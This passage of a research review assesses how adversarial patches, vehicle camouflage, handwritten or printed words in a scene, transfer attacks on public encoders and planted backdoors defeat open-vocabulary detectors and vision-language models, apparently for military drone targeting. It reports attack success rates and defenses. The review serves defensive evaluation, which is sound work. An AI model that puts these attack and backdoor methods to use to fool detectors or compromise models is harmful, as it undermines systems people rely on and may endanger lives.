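Any square on a person's chest hides part of the person, so a model may fail even if the square is blank. Liang and colleagues therefore first ran each model with a plain gray square the same size as the adversarial patch. They kept the images on which the model still put a box on the person with an IoU of at least 0.5, then measured how often the adversarial patch made it fail on those images. They call this the conditional attack success rate.

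Suppose a model finds the person in 90 of 100 images with the gray square, and in 45 of those 90 with the pattern. The rate is then 50%. A count over all 100 images could give 55 failures, but that would include 10 images in which the model also misses the person with the gray square.

The drawback is that each model is tested on a different set of images, and a weak model's set is easier. On street scenes with the gray square, the VLM MiniCPM-V found the person in only 366 of 999 images. The pattern made it fail on 9.6% of those, so it still found about 331 people, a third of the total. A low failure rate means that the pattern did little extra damage, not that the model found most of the people.

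### Large differences within each family

The table gives the conditional failure rates. The "familiar" images are 331 photographs from the collections the researchers used to make the patches. The street images come from Waymo's self-driving cars. The "no box" columns give the part of each rate from cases where the model returned nothing.

| Model | Type | Familiar images | No box | Street images | No box |
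|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Closed-set | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| YOLO26s | Closed-set | 65.3% | 62.2% | 38.7% | 31.0% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Closed-set | 61.9% | 53.5% | 80.4% | 61.2% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | Open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
| Grounding DINO (base) | Open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |
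| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

The closed-set detectors failed on 61.9% to 78.3% of familiar images, the open-vocabulary detectors on 18.2% to 63.6%, and the VLMs on 9.2% to 57.7%. The newer models did better on average, but the smaller Grounding DINO did slightly worse than the best closed-set detector. Failure rates vary so much within each newer family that whether a model accepts text does not determine how vulnerable it is.

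Model size does not explain the results either. The closed-set detectors were by far the smallest models, with 10 to 20 million weights, which could account for some of their poor results. But among the VLMs, the smallest, MiniCPM-V, had the lowest failure rate, and PaliGemma had a failure rate of 55.2% while LFM2.5, which is almost the same size, had one of 14.3%.

How a model produces its answer is a better explanation. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin each box with a special token. The patches for the VLMs were designed to make the start of the answer unlikely, and without that token the model produces no box. The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text, so a patch can shift the box but rarely removes it. Liang and colleagues tested only patches meant to suppress detection. A patch meant to move the box might do much more harm to these three models, so their low rates are weak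 evidence of robustness.

Their boxes were also often only roughly right. Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-VL's failure rate from 20.1% to 95.6%, but InternVL3's only from 57.7% to 62.8%. An IoU of 0.9 is stricter than most searches need, but a system that measures a target or aims at part of it needs a tight box.

A low success rate can also reflect a poor attack. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) first made a pattern that worked against one model on only 0.5% of images, no better than an ordinary marking. After they fixed a fault in their optimization, a new pattern worked on 5.9%. Each of the eleven models was tested with a single patch, so nobody knows how much its score would change with a second attempt at making the patch.

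### The effect of the confidence threshold

The comparison between detectors also depends on the confidence threshold, which the user chooses. Liang and colleagues followed common practice by using 0.5 for the closed-set detectors and 0.3 for the open-vocabulary ones, then varied the threshold.

| Detector | Threshold 0.1 | Default threshold | Highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% (at 0.5) | 83.8% (at 0.7) |
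| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (at 0.5) | 68.6% (at 0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% (at 0.3) | 23.1% (at 0.4) |
| Grounding DINO (base) | 3.6% | 54.9% (at 0.3) | 77.4% (at 0.4) |

At a confidence threshold of 0.1, the larger Grounding DINO almost always found the person despite the patch. The patch had mostly lowered the model's confidence in a correct box without removing the box. An operator who suspects patches could therefore lower the threshold and recover many targets without retraining.

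The study doesn't measure how many false alarms a threshold of 0.1 would produce. Every image contained exactly one person, and a detector passed if any of its boxes landed on that person, no matter how many other boxes it drew. On mostly empty military footage, that threshold could produce far more false alarms than anyone could check.

### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

A model can fail this test by returning no box, putting a box on the patch, or putting a box somewhere else. Liang and colleagues argue that the last two are more dangerous because the output looks normal. If a robot queries the model for the person in front of it and gets no box, its software can stop or repeat the query, but a normal-looking box in the wrong place gives the software no reason to do either.

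A box on the patch also distorts any estimate the system makes from the box's size. The patches were half as wide as the box around the person, so software that judges distance by width would place the person about twice as far away.

On the street images, both Grounding DINO models shifted heavily toward these less visible failures.

| Model and images | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | All failures |
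|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, familiar | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% | 63.6% |
| Tiny, street | 8.8% | 16.6% | 36.7% | 62.1% |
| Base, familiar | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 54.9% |
| Base, street | 1.4% | 18.0% | 20.9% | 40.2% |

The larger model failed less often on the street, but it returned a box in 97% of its failures there, compared with 46% on familiar images. For the smaller model, the share rose from 22% to 86%. The closed-set detectors and YOLO-World still failed mostly by returning no box.

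Some of the shift may come from the counting method. A detector can report several boxes, and street scenes are full of poles, signs and parked cars. If a detector had already mistaken a signpost for a person and the patch then removed the correct box, the failure would count as "box elsewhere" instead of "no box", even though the patch had not moved anything. This cannot explain why boxes on the patch itself became more common for both models.

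How visible a failure is also depends on the task. When a drone is already following a truck, an operator can easily notice that the box has disappeared. During a search, the operator doesn't know the truck is there and expects most frames to be empty. A misplaced box might even help, since an operator who checks a box on a truck's roof decal will see the truck. A missing box can therefore be the worst of the three failures for a person reviewing images, while a misplaced one is probably the worst for a drone steering itself.

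The VLMs that never returned an empty answer are poorly suited to searching in any case. According to Liang and colleagues, such models output coordinates whether or not the target is visible. Without a separate check that a target is present, they could report one in every empty frame.

### Rewording the prompt while the patch stays the same

If a patch depends on the exact words of the prompt, an operator might defeat it by rewording the prompt. Liang and colleagues tested this on the five VLMs by keeping each patch fixed and trying three other wordings.

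| Model | Original prompt | Best rewording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 39.2% | 57.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 19.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 17.1% | 17.9% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Eleven of the 15 rewordings lowered the failure rate. LFM2.5 became almost immune, and InternVL3's rate fell by half with the best rewording. But all three of MiniCPM-V's rewordings raised its failure rate, which went from 9.2% to 42.7% when the prompt began with "Identify the person" and no longer told the model to output only the box. On average across the five models, the failure rate fell from 31.3% to 26.2%.

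MiniCPM-V's result is odd because the researchers designed its patch for the original prompt, where it should have worked best. Perhaps the other wordings make the model less stable with any busy pattern on the person's chest. A plain gray control square does not test this, but a random colorful one would have.

An operator cannot tell from a prompt's wording whether it will help against a patch. Finding out requires images of the patch in use, which the operator will not have when an adversary has just fielded it. Testers could make their own patches and pick the prompt that holds up best against those, but that prompt may not work as well against the adversary's patch.

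Running several wordings together avoids having to choose one. If the system accepts a box from any of them, it should miss fewer targets but will also collect every prompt's false alarms. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) tested averaging the prompts instead, without any attack, on a system that uses CLIP to choose among a detector's boxes. Averaging made the results more consistent but no more accurate, and often selected a worse region.

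Rewording may also fail because a patch changes the image features before the model compares them with the text, and new words cannot restore information that those features have lost. *Robust Onion* (2026) found that language did little to recover accuracy once noise had degraded the visual features of open-vocabulary detectors. But noise differs from a patch, which may leave the rest of the image intact, and LFM2.5's improvement shows that the right words sometimes help.

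*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes textures covering a whole car, designed to disrupt a driving model's image features however the user words the prompt. In simulation, the texture caused errors in 78% of planning tasks, 56% of prediction tasks and 28% of perception tasks, while a random texture caused none. The attack was least effective on perception, the task closest to detection.

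Rewording the prompt is therefore worth trying when a model behaves strangely, because it takes seconds. *PDA* (2026) includes automatic paraphrasing in a proposed defense for VLMs. But a new prompt doesn't change the weights, so an adversary who has studied the model can still use that knowledge. New weights might force the adversary to make a new pattern. Some of the test photographs showed people wearing shirts with patterns designed to fool older detectors, and those shirts had no noticeable effect on any of the eleven models.

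### Patterns the size of a vehicle

The eleven-model study tested patches on people, so its results for shirts may not hold for trucks. A vehicle's large, flat, rigid panels suit a printed pattern, but a drone often views the vehicle from much farther away.

Shrestha and colleagues placed two-meter decals on the roofs of vehicles in a simulated city and viewed the vehicles from above. One of the models they tested was CLIPSeg, which takes a text prompt and outlines the matching object instead of drawing a box around it. They designed the decals against two closed-set models, not CLIPSeg. As a control, they used an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. The table shows how often CLIPSeg missed a vehicle that it had outlined correctly without a decal.

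| Prompt | Ordinary marking | Pattern in a real printer's colors | Pattern in generic colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a car" | 32.6% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| "a parked car" | 37.0% | 41.4% | 53.6% |

The ordinary marking alone defeated CLIPSeg about a third of the time, and the printable pattern added only 4 to 11 percentage points. Without the marking as a control, the pattern would have looked several times as effective as it was. Changing the prompt from "a car" to "a parked car" made little difference. With a third prompt, "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg outlined no vehicles well enough to count, even with no decal.

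The same marking defeated five of the six closed-set segmentation models on at most 1.2% of vehicles, and the four closed-set detectors on 1.1% to 4.9%. Shrestha and colleagues had fine-tuned all the closed-set models on images from the simulated city, but not CLIPSeg. CLIPSeg's worse result may therefore reflect its lack of in-domain training more than a weakness of text prompts. CLIPSeg also dates from 2022, and the test used only three vehicles (a box truck and two pickups).

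*R-PGA* (2026) describes an adversarial pattern that covers an entire car, which gives the attacker more room than a patch. The pattern was designed against the closed-set detector YOLOv3 and tested in simulation from many angles at 5 to 20 meters. It cut YOLOv3's AP50 from 52.5 to 2.3, and four of five other closed-set detectors also fell below 6. GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector, fell only from 93.9 to 67.5, and DINO, another large detector, fell even less, from 89.9 to 74.2. If this is the closed-set detector of that name, broad training or size probably protected both models, and GLIP's text input probably contributed little. Nobody optimized the pattern against GLIP, so its score is a best case for the defender.

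General-purpose VLMs did much worse against repainting that blends a vehicle into its surroundings. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and other institutions, tested this in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They edited photographs to make each vehicle look like nearby grass, trees or buildings while also lowering a closed-set detector's confidence. When VLMs judged whether a vehicle was present, their accuracy fell from 96.3% to about 11% on aerial images and from 87.5% to about 32% on ground-level photographs.

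Ordinary camouflage probably explains at least part of that drop. A car in the aerial images is only about 36 pixels long, and a person might also miss one with the color and texture of a tree. The volunteers in the study judged how well each vehicle matched its surroundings, not how easily they could find it. GLIP was tested on a car that was close and fairly large. Broad training may help a model recognize a strangely painted car in plain view but do little when the car is small and closely matches its background.

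### Printed patterns

All the scores so far come from digital images. Liang and colleagues limited their patches to colors that a printer can roughly reproduce, but never printed one. Printing dulls colors and a camera blurs fine detail, so a patch that works in a digital image may fail outdoors.

The patch design that works best in digital tests can be less reliable once printed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around it. The strips worked best against the closed-set detector YOLOv3 in digital images, but the roof patch was more reliable when printed because it was always visible to the camera.

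Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, put it on model vehicles and took matched photographs with and without it. In the 21 usable pairs, a closed-set detector never lost the vehicle. With no successes in n trials, the highest true rate that fits the data at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for 21 pairs is 13.3%. The simulated rate they compare this with was 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether printing had weakened the pattern.

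Flying higher may protect a drone's detector from adversarial patches more than the choice of model does. In the simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead, the printable pattern defeated one of the closed-set models it was designed against on 69.1% of vehicles from 19 to 30 meters up, but on 3.6% from 50 to 63 meters. A larger pattern would presumably work from higher up, if the vehicle had a panel big enough to hold it. No known study has printed a vehicle-sized pattern designed against an open-vocabulary detector and filmed it from a drone.

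## Attacks that enter through language and shared encoders

Liang and colleagues had to compute a separate patch for each of their eleven models. Other attacks require less knowledge of the fielded system. A model that matches pictures to words may respond to a word written in the scene, and a model built on a public encoder has weaknesses that anyone can study in advance.

### Words in the scene

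In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that a misleading label on an object could override CLIP's recognition of it, as *QuISE* (2026) recounts. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how common this weakness still is. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. As a control, the team covered the writing with the note's own color. Each model had to label each photograph with either the object's name or the written word. Across 99 encoders, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows two of these encoders and six larger VLMs.

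| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, large) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (base) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion weights | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

In the SCAM test, OpenAI's CLIP encoder picked the written word about two times out of three, compared with half the time for guessing. Both LLaVA models contain that encoder, yet the larger one got 85% right, which suggests that a bigger language model can make up for much of the encoder's weakness. Models of that size don't fit on a small drone. The newest model tested dates from May 2025, and no scores are known for later ones.

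The weakness can also spread through training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders of the same design trained on different selections from one image collection. With the writing visible, the encoder trained on the unfiltered collection scored 89%, while one trained only on pictures that OpenAI's CLIP had matched well to their captions scored 71%. An encoder from a different developer can therefore inherit CLIP's reliance on text if CLIP was used to filter its training data.

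The test is harsher than a search for vehicles in one respect, because the written word was always one of the two possible answers. If an operator searches only for trucks and tanks, the word "taxi" on a truck cannot become its label, though it might still lower the truck's score. Accuracy fell as the notes took up more of the picture, so writing on a truck that is only a few dozen pixels long would probably have little effect. All the words were in English, so the results don't show how these models respond to Cyrillic.

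*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) follows this kind of error through to a physical action. In the simulation, a household robot searches for a named object. A detector draws boxes and CLIP compares the contents of each box with the name, much as the Johns Hopkins pipeline has a VLM name military vehicles. When the researchers put a printed label with the object's name near the robot's route, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped, because the label scored about the same as the real object, which scored between 0.28 and 0.30. Other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. In three runs the robot took a knife because the label was visible behind it, inside the same box.

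The label acted as a decoy because its text matched the prompt, though it looked nothing like the target. Iranmanesh and Liu had added CLIP to the robot to represent newer designs. The robot's original detector was Detic, which they argue, based on its design, would not have made this mistake. They also cite CHAI, a study that optimized both the wording and the appearance of signs and misled aerial object tracking in up to 95.5% of cases.

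One defense is to make the encoder ignore writing. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this without retraining by switching off the components that carry information about text through CLIP. On medical images, written labels lowered accuracy by up to 22.1%, and the method recovered up to 19.3%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) made similar changes to the encoders inside several larger VLMs, which then answered questions more accurately about images containing misleading text.

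However, some writing is useful. In driving tests described in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right but drove past a "Road Closed" sign. On a road near the front, the word "ambulance" can help a detector tell a medical vehicle from a target, and a detector that ignored all writing would lose that information.

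### Practicing on public encoders

Several models in earlier sections reuse public encoders. CastDet and SOAR, the detectors for overhead images, use RemoteCLIP, and PaliGemma uses SigLIP. An adversary can download the same encoder and test patterns on it long before encountering the fielded system.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, measured how well such patterns work on encoders that the attacker has not used. They computed a single faint pattern with the help of public CLIP-type encoders, then added it to every image shown to nine other encoders. Their success rate is the share of accuracy lost,

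success = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. A pattern computed on one encoder reached 48.4% on average over eight sets of images. Drawing on 16 encoders raised this to 69.2%, and on 64 to 75.6%. The 64-encoder pattern also affected four larger VLMs, but much less evenly. Their losses ranged from 4% to 67%, depending on the model and the task.

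These results apply to digital images. The pattern covers the whole frame, whereas someone painting a truck controls only the truck. The main experiments involved classifying, retrieving and describing images, and included no detectors or printed objects.

Research on closed-set detectors gives a rough idea of how well patterns transfer from one detector to another. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches designed against YOLOv2, an older detector. Earlier patch designs hardly affected newer detectors, which kept recall and precision above 95%, but the latest design lowered F1 to 75% on YOLOv8 and 79% on YOLOv10. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) used drone images of vehicles from paired visible and infrared cameras. A pattern designed against YOLOv8 succeeded 91% and 59% of the time against two other detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object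 Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that printed patches designed on two detectors also worked on detectors not used in the design.

Adversaries can therefore practice on other models to attack closed-set detectors too. But if a force uses a public encoder, an adversary who knows or guesses which one can practice on part of the real system. How much this helps against a detector is unclear, because developers usually train the encoder further when they build the detector. No known study has designed a pattern on a public encoder, put it on a real vehicle and tested it against a detector built from that encoder.

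Some open-vocabulary detectors do not contain CLIP. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2025) describes Grounding DINO as combining the Swin image encoder with the BERT text encoder. A pattern designed on CLIP would have no special advantage against Grounding DINO, although both of its encoders are also public.

### Backdoors planted during adaptation

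Raj and Arora's own experiments concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model. A backdoored model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. In their scenario, a user has a few hundred labeled images and pays an outside party to adapt Grounding DINO to them. The outsider leaves the original weights unchanged and tunes only the prompts, which here are about 200,000 numbers added to the model's processing of images and text, rather than typed words.

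The table shows the results on three of the six datasets for a backdoor that makes the detector mislabel any object carrying the trigger. The trigger was a digital patch covering about 1% of the object's box.

| Dataset | AP before adaptation | AP after, no trigger | AP after, with trigger | Objects given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 61.5 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 79% |
| Aerial drone images | 15.1 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 83% |
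| Thermal images | 54.2 | 78.2 | 55.0 | 92% |

A customer who tested the aerial model on ordinary images would see its AP triple and have every reason to accept it.

Raj and Arora also made a version of the attack that causes objects to disappear from the output. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on every dataset, but they warn that a model can score well on this measure just by missing objects whether or not the trigger is present. On the aerial images, the trigger lowered AP for the targeted class only from 39.8 to 35.2. On the vehicle images, it lowered AP from 83.5 to 6.8.

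Defenses had mixed results. When the testers changed the typed class name from "Bus" to "A Bus", the mislabeling rate on vehicles fell from 79% to 4%, but "Buses" lowered it only to 71%. Raj and Arora think an attacker could get around this defense by training on several versions of the name. Blanking out random parts of the image hurt normal detection more than it weakened the backdoor.

In *IAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in VLMs that locate objects from a description. They fine-tuned the models themselves, altering 5% of the training images. With the trigger present, the models drew a box around an object the attacker had chosen in 26% to 68% of cases, whatever the user had asked for. Retraining on clean data lowered the success rate only slightly, from 66.9% to 63.6% in one test. The trigger is a faint pattern computed separately for each image, so the attack suits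 someone who can tamper with image files better than someone who can only paint a vehicle.

A force that adapts a model on its own data can still inherit a backdoor from the encoder it starts with. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, put a backdoor into pretrained encoders and suppressed it so that it became active only after a user fine-tuned the encoder on clean data. In one test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with one collection of overhead images and the user fine-tuned on another. The trigger then made the model label other scenes as parking lots 87% of the time with ResNet-50, an older encoder, and 49% of the time with a version of CLIP.

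That study classified whole images and did not test detectors. The attacker also had to predict the user's task and have similar images. In a test on images of digits, the backdoor almost never worked when the user fine-tuned on digits in a very different style. But a military user's task may be easy to predict, and overhead images of common vehicles are easy to find.

Adapting a model with few labels and little computing therefore does not reduce the need for trusted data and testing. A test set without the trigger cannot expose a backdoor, however many images it contains. The force also has to know where the encoder came from, who supplied the images and who ran the training. Frequent updates make this harder. If, for illustration, each outsourced update had an independent 1% chance of being tampered with, the chance of at least one bad update in a year would be about 2% with two updates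 and about 41% (1 − 0.99^52) with weekly updates.

Typed prompts and exemplars have an advantage here because a person can check them before use by reading the words and looking at the pictures, which is impossible with 200,000 tuned numbers.

### Robust encoders, private fine-tuning and mixed models

Developers can harden an encoder by training it on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) did this from the start of CLIP's training and found that VLMs built on the resulting encoder were also more robust. Adversarial training from scratch takes a lot of computing, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes fine-tuning an existing encoder as the less demanding option.

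Adversarial training gives only partial protection. In the tests on drone images of vehicles, it lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to 52%. Huang and colleagues also say that encoders trained this way are not robust to other kinds of attack, including patches. The training usually involves small changes to pixels, so there is little reason to expect it to stop a model from responding to written words.

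Another option is to fine-tune a public encoder privately and keep the new weights secret. An adversary can then practice attacks only on an approximation of the fielded model. Heavy fine-tuning may also weaken some attacks. Jin and colleagues found CLIP harder to compromise than ResNet-50, and suggest this is because fine-tuning changes CLIP's embeddings more. But their backdoor needs fine-tuning to become active, so keeping the final weights secret does not protect against it. Private fine-tuning also requires in-domain data, which reduces the savings that made these models attractive.

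A force could also run two different models and accept a detection from either. Suppose a pattern defeats each model on 60% of vehicles. If their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle only 36% of the time. If they share an encoder and always fail together, both miss it 60% of the time, and the second model adds computing time and false alarms without detecting any more of these vehicles.

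Models with different names can still fail in the same way, which makes it hard to choose ones that fail differently. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) studied attacks on software that detects AI-generated images. Attacks designed on other encoders succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time against DINOv2, a public encoder trained on images without captions. Attacks designed on DINOv2, however, transferred to weaker encoders. This suggests pairing an image-text encoder with one trained in another way. But DINOv2 cannot match typed prompts without further training, so the second model might have to be a closed-set detector that needs retraining for each new target.

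### Repairing a flawed encoder

When a closed-set detector fails on striped trucks, developers collect pictures of them and retrain the detector. The same approach works for an open-vocabulary detector if the encoder represents the stripes but the later layers use that information poorly. If the encoder is at fault, every system built on it has the same problem, and developers may not be able to fix it one system at a time.

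Changing an encoder is difficult because the rest of the model has learned to work with its embeddings. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, where adversarially training the frozen SigLIP encoder would mean retraining the entire VLM. Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on their test, keeping the language model and training method the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell.

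*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes training the hardened encoder to keep its embeddings close to the original encoder's, so that developers can swap it in without retraining everything else. Embeddings that are close together score almost the same on any prompt, so most existing prompts and thresholds should keep working.

The same constraint limits what the repair can fix. It can stop a faint pattern from shifting a truck's embedding, but it cannot separate two things that the old encoder represented almost identically, such as a real tank and a good dummy. It also cannot stop the encoder from treating the written word "truck" as a truck, because the written word's new embedding has to stay close to the old one.

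Some flaws of this second kind have their own easy fixes, such as switching off the components that respond to text, and backdoors may too. CLIP-Inspector, a tool for finding backdoors in CLIP models, flagged all five compromised models that Jin and colleagues tested it on, and its repair cut the trigger's success rate to about 2%. But it works only on CLIP, and several more general defenses failed.

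When the encoder's ordinary embeddings are wrong and no such fix exists, developers have to train or obtain a new encoder, retrain the layers that depended on the old one, and recompute any stored exemplars. CLIP's original training used 400 million pairs of images and captions, so most armed forces would have to adapt an existing encoder or wait for a large developer to release a better one. Replacing the encoder also requires more testing. If ten systems share it and each uses 20 prompts, testers must recheck 200 prompts and their thresholds, whereas a single closed-set detector would need one retraining and one round of tests.

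This should happen less often than a change of paint, because a broadly trained encoder already represents many colors and patterns. It can also be worth the effort, since one better encoder can improve all ten systems, whereas closed-set detectors with the same weakness would each need a separate repair. Until the new encoder is ready, though, an adversary who has found the flaw may be able to use it against all ten systems.
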